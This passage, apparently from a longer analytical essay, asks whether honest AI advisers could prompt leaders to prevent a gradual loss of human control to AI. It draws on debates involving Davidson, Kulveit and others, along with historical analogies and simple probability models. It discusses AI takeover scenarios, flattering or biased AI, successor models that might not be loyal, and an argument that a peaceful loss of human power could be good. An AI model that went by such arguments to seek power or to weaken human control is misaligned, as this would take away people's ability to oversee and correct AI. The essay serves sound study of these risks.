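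A bigger worry is that AI may not be honest. Davidson imagined companies that know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. In his scenario, governments also want AI that justifies their competition with other countries. A company might come to believe its own assurances, leaving its owners without honest advice. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but he doubted that the market would suppress every warning. AI has to be accurate on tasks that people can check, and that accuracy may carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own staff.

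Exxon's history suggests that Davidson may be right about the staff but too hopeful about everyone else. Exxon's managers received accurate climate projections while the company told the public that the science was too uncertain. If AI companies did the same, their leaders would get the warning, but the voters who might have pressed them to act would not. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber worries that companies will subtly bias their AI against concerns about catastrophic risk. He also thinks people may find it too difficult to tell truthful AI from AI that its makers merely call truthful.

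### Whether leaders would believe the warning

Leaders often choose bad advisers or ignore good ones. One reply to Davidson called this pattern "conservation of wisdom", a phrase borrowed from Steve Byrnes. A leader who surrounds himself with flatterers could also pick a flattering AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Greenspan and other officials heard good warnings and rejected them.

In most of the other cases, however, disbelief was not the main obstacle. Governments accepted the warnings about climate change, antibiotic resistance and pandemic flu long before they took sufficient action, if they ever did. If AI advisers are honest and persistent, many leaders will probably believe them too.

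Goldhaber hopes that honest AI would also change what people believe about each other. People may keep quiet about a view because they think few others share it, and when they discover that many do, support can spread quickly (a preference cascade). If everyone had a good adviser and knew that everyone else had one, each person could infer that others had reached the same conclusion about AI. The low guesses in the 125-country climate survey give this idea some support, though correcting such guesses only modestly increased donations in the American experiment. The cascade also requires advisers that reason in similar ways, and advisers that each flattered their own user would tell people different things.

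### Whether leaders would give up the gains

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it. If a chief executive slows down because of an AI's warning, investors may leave and the board may hire a replacement who is willing to continue. Charles Prince made a similar complaint about leaving the buyout loan business before 2008.

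The optimistic commenter thought self-interest would be enough even without coordination. Shareholders and directors want to keep their power, so they should vote against any arrangement that would take it away. A pessimistic commenter replied that human decisions would be too slow. Once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits hours or weeks for real people to decide will lose to one that doesn't. The optimist answered that people could let a loyal AI run the company and still decide what to do with the profits.

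The pessimist then proposed a thought experiment about two competing teams, each made up of humans and AI:

1. Both teams start with their humans in charge, and each decides whether they should stay in charge for the next week.
2. Team A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week.
3. Team B's humans ask for the same thing, on condition that they are sure to stay in charge.
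4. The team with more power at the end of the week survives.

The pessimist predicted that Team A would survive but that its humans would no longer be in power. Team A can use any plan that Team B can, but Team B only uses plans that keep humans in charge. With equally good AI, Team B can therefore never do better than Team A, and it does worse whenever the most effective plan takes humans out of charge. Honest AI could explain all this to both teams in advance, and Team A might still go ahead because it feared losing to Team B.

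The optimist asked why both teams couldn't survive. A company that falls slightly behind usually loses some customers rather than disappearing. The important question is then how much power Team B loses and whether the losses continue. The table assumes the teams start out equal.

| Cost to Team B of keeping humans in charge | B's share of their combined power after one year | After three years |
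|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10% of its power, once | 47% | 47% |
| 1% of its power every week | 37% | 17% |

The optimist expects that if people can make AI loyal, doing so will be only a small disadvantage. Team B's AI could compete in exactly the same way as Team A's while letting humans decide how the resources are finally used. If luck gives one team a lead of up to three months and the leader takes everything, Team B would still win almost half the time.

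If people haven't yet learned to make AI loyal, Team B does worse. Suppose it spends an extra month on the problem and has a 50 percent chance of solving it. It now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, so its chance of winning with loyal AI is one in six.

The pessimist expects such trade-offs to recur. An honest AI might report that it could build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90 percent chance of being loyal, and a leader might knowingly accept that risk. If leaders accepted five such offers in a row, the chance that all five successors were loyal would be only 59 percent.

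The financial crisis supports the pessimist, because Countrywide's executives understood the danger of their loans and kept making them. The conduct of AI companies in 2026 also supports the pessimist. Amodei believes the danger is serious and delayed one model by at least six weeks, but he rejected a general pause. The ozone treaty is a better precedent for the optimist, because it removed DuPont's fear that foreign rivals would keep selling CFCs. A rule that made both teams keep humans in charge could remove Team A's advantage in the same way.

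### Whether rivals could agree

Davidson thinks rivals could reach such an agreement because they face each other repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose two rivals earn 3 points each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If one betrayal ends cooperation for good, cooperating earns at least as much on average as cheating, as long as there is always at least a 50 percent chance of another round.

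Trade between stable countries easily meets that condition. A race to build superintelligence might not, because a country has little reason to worry about later rounds if it thinks one successful betrayal would give it a permanent lead. Davidson's case is therefore strongest for slow changes, such as handing over parts of the economy, and weaker when companies are racing to automate AI research.

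The rivals would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits of cooperation, and according to one reply to Davidson, no division is clearly correct. A country that is ahead may want to keep its lead, while one that is behind may insist on equality.

Checking compliance could be just as hard. Davidson imagined two countries whose AIs tried to verify each other's commitments. Each AI would need to inspect the other's code and training data for anything hidden, but neither country would allow this because the inspecting AI might pass secrets to its owner. Goldhaber hopes that AI advisers could help design hardware and institutions that solve this problem, but governments would still have to trust the designs enough to use them.

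### Acting in time and making it last

Davidson argues for waiting because a gradual loss of control would give people time to learn. They could watch the early stages and respond with better knowledge and better AI, whereas if AI suddenly seized power, they might understand the danger only when it was too late.

Another commenter pointed out that climate policy already had its "oracle IPCC report". Governments received decades of authoritative warnings about a gradual harm, and emissions kept rising. The comparison is slightly unfair because climate policies have reduced the warming that researchers now expect. But if losing control of AI follows the same pattern, a partial response could leave people with too little power to complete it.

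Losing control of AI could take away people's power to fix the problem, whereas climate change does not directly take away a parliament's power to tax carbon. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human control over the economy, culture and the state could reinforce one another. People who no longer earn wages, for example, would have less money to influence politics, and so less chance of getting the state to protect their incomes.

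Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. An honest warning mainly improves sensing, and AI advisers could also improve decisions. Neither helps much if the people receiving the advice can no longer intervene. One commenter imagined asking an honest AI about a government slipping out of human control. The AI replied that the government needed massive reform, but that it couldn't help because officials oversaw it and the advice would be illegal.

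An example shows the danger of waiting for clearer evidence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that leaders believe the warning this year and an 80 percent chance that a reform would still work. Each year of visible decline makes belief 10 percentage points more likely and success 10 points less likely. If the two are independent, the chance that leaders believe the warning and the reform would still work rises from 16 percent to a peak of 25 percent after three years, then falls to 9 percent after seven.

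A successful reform would also have to last. Britain let its pandemic stockpile decay within a decade, whereas the ozone treaty, which has regular reviews and trade penalties, has survived for almost 40 years. Scientists detected illegal production of CFC-11 by measuring the air. There would be no equally simple way to measure how much authority a company had secretly given to AI, and the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became cheaper and more capable.

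### Doubts about the gradual scenario

Some critics think people would resist a gradual loss of control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that slows it, such as protests, strikes and political conflict. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and notes that the workers AI now displaces are often skilled professionals who may be better at organising.

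Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change caused by people's expectations of advanced AI. If he is right, a warning that leaders ignored could still work by mobilising the public before AI became powerful enough to take control. But he accepts that people may ignore the warnings, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. The Luddites are not an encouraging example either, since power looms spread despite their resistance.

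Davidson doubted that humans as a whole would lose power if AI did what its owners wanted. People could still own the companies and tax their profits even if nobody earned wages. He guessed that total disempowerment with loyal AI was about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit answered that people can legally own something without having real power over it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it.

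In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly said that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. A reader of Davidson's post objected that English kings hardly lost power through unnoticed steps. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II. Either way, seeing a threat did not ensure that people could stop it.

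Most people today are probably glad that kings and aristocrats lost their power. In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is loyal and more competent than people. A leader who agreed with either of them might believe a forecast that humans will lose control and see no reason to prevent it from coming true. An honest adviser would therefore have to explain what people would lose if they lost control, as well as predict that it would happen.

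### How losing control differs from the earlier harms

| | Climate change and antibiotic resistance | Loss of human control | Effect on the chance of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to act** | Most large economies, or nearly every country | A few companies and states at first | Favourable |
| **Who suffers** | Mostly people other than the decision-makers | Possibly the decision-makers too | Favourable if leaders expect to suffer |
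| **When** | Much of the harm is decades away | Possibly within leaders' lifetimes | Favourable |
| **Help with planning** | Mostly human experts | AI as well | Favourable if the AI is honest |
| **Danger point** | Uncertain | Uncertain and hard to define | Unfavourable |
| **Each harmful step** | Brings an immediate benefit | Brings an immediate benefit | Unfavourable |
| **Ability to respond** | Mostly survives the harm | May decline as control does | Unfavourable |

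The small number of decision-makers is an advantage, but it may not last. If an agreement needs every member to comply and each has an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, an agreement among five members has a 77 percent chance of success and one among 20 has a 36 percent chance. Davidson's own pessimistic scenario has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. An agreement would therefore be much easier early on, while there are few decision-makers.

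It should also help that the harm is near, because people discount near losses less than distant ones. But leaders who expect to stay rich and powerful for most of their lives may not feel that the harm is near. One reply to Davidson gave the hypothetical example of a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover.

AI could help with planning by comparing thousands of possible treaties and predicting who would object to each. That would be more useful than another general warning, because governments in the earlier cases often agreed about the danger but not about who should pay. But AI could also help companies find ways around the rules. Planning could not easily remove the uncertainty about when control becomes impossible to recover, and in the threshold experiments even moderate uncertainty stopped most groups from cooperating.

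Each harmful step also looks reasonable on its own. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operations may treat more patients, and a ministry that lets AI draft its regulations may finish them sooner. Neither gives up much human control, so even a leader who believes the general warning has little reason to refuse the next step. Doctors face a similar choice when one more antibiotic prescription would help their patient.

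Leaders' self-interest is the main reason to expect a better response than in the earlier cases, but it protects only leaders. If Davidson is right that power is more likely to pass to a small group of people than to AI, honest advisers could warn that group in time and help it keep control. Everyone else could still lose their influence. The optimistic commenter accepted much of this and said the typical person shouldn't find the argument reassuring.
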